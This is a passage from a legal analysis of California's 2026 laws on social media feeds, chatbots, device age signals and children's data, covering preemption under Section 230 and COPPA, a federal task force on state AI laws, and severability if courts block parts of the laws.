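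Courts can still block rules about design. In December 2024, Davila blocked SB 976's default limits on notifications at night and during school hours. Chatbot companies could cite that order against SB 1119's default ban on push notifications. He also blocked a rule that forced platforms to disclose information. That decision could affect the Attorney General's draft requirement to publish how accurately age checks identify minors.

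### When federal law overrides state law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The social media companies suing over AB 1709 rely on Section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's posts. According to The Dispute Index, Google argues that Section 230 overrides the limits on both feeds and autoplay, but makes its First Amendment claim only against the feed limits. If Google won only its First Amendment claim, it would still have to turn off autoplay for under-16s.

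The companies' best argument is that recommending a video is part of publishing it. They can cite a 2019 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit treated a website's recommendations of user groups as publishing and gave the website immunity. The state can cite *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed, where the parents blamed the company's design rather than anyone's post. AB 1709 falls between those cases because it regulates a design feature that works by selecting other people's posts. Davila's August order did not address Section 230, so the state faces uncertainty on this point. Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to immunity because their own systems generate the replies.

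The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 raises a different conflict. It requires certain online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. The requirement covers, among others, services with actual knowledge of the child's age, and California's signal will give thousands of developers that knowledge. The federal act also bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its terms. A developer could argue that California is in effect expanding a federal duty and, through AB 2246, adding its own rules for the same data.

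California has the stronger argument on preemption. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit read that bar narrowly and reasoned that state laws may supplement the federal act. A company can usually follow both sets of rules by applying the stricter one. The case for preemption is even weaker for 13- to 17-year-olds, whom the federal act doesn't cover.

The chatbot law, SB 1119, is also at risk from federal opposition to state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order itself cannot cancel a state law, because only an act of Congress or a valid federal rule can preempt one. It did not exempt state child safety protections from the task force's lawsuits, but it told officials drafting a national AI law to leave lawful ones alone. SB 1119 is therefore safer than most state AI laws, though Congress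 could still override it.

### What would survive a partial defeat

When a court finds part of a law invalid, it must decide whether the rest can stand, a question called severability. California courts ask whether the invalid words can be removed cleanly, whether the rest works without them, and whether legislators would have passed the rest on its own. The Ninth Circuit removed SB 976's rule on likes and kept the rest. In the design code case, it lifted the block on the law's valid parts because it could not yet tell whether they depended on the invalid ones.

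The four laws of 2026 are separate statutes, so a ruling against the device law would not automatically end the others.

| If courts block | Social media (AB 1709) | Chatbots (SB 1119) | Child-accessible services (AB 2246) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device law | The fallback check becomes the first check | The fallback check, or protections for everyone | Probably the business's own estimate, or protections for everyone |
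| SB 976's age determination | The signal still works, but platforms have no set method without it | The signal, or protections for everyone | No change |
| Both | The ban remains without a set way to check age | Protections for everyone | Probably the business's own estimate, or protections for everyone |
| The limits on feeds | The autoplay ban remains | No change | No change |

If the courts blocked the device law, AB 2246 would be affected least, because a business can give all its customers a child's privacy settings. Social media platforms and chatbot operators would have to use the fallback check far more often, so more adults would be asked for face scans or documents. That would strengthen a First Amendment challenge to the fallback check.

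If courts blocked both age checks, operators could comply with SB 1119 only by giving adults the same time limits and restrictions on romance as children. Adults would then have a strong claim that the law burdened far more speech than necessary, and a court might conclude that the protections for minors could not work without an age check. AB 1709 would be easier to defend because a platform could still be liable for knowingly or negligently giving an addictive feature to a child under 16, though negligence would be harder to prove without a required age check.

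If the Ninth Circuit held that personalised feeds are protected speech and that the state had not justified restricting them, the feed limits in both SB 976 and AB 1709 could fall. If a court objected only to AB 1709's lack of a parental exception, SB 976 would still apply to under-16s, and a parent could approve the feed for a 14-year-old. In either case, devices would continue to send users' age ranges.

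Even if Google, Meta and TikTok win completely, their competitors might still have to follow AB 1709, because the three companies have asked for orders covering only their own services. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal judges generally may not extend such orders beyond what the parties need. Snapchat and Reddit would have to keep following the law unless they won their own cases, a higher court struck it down more broadly, or the state stopped enforcing it.
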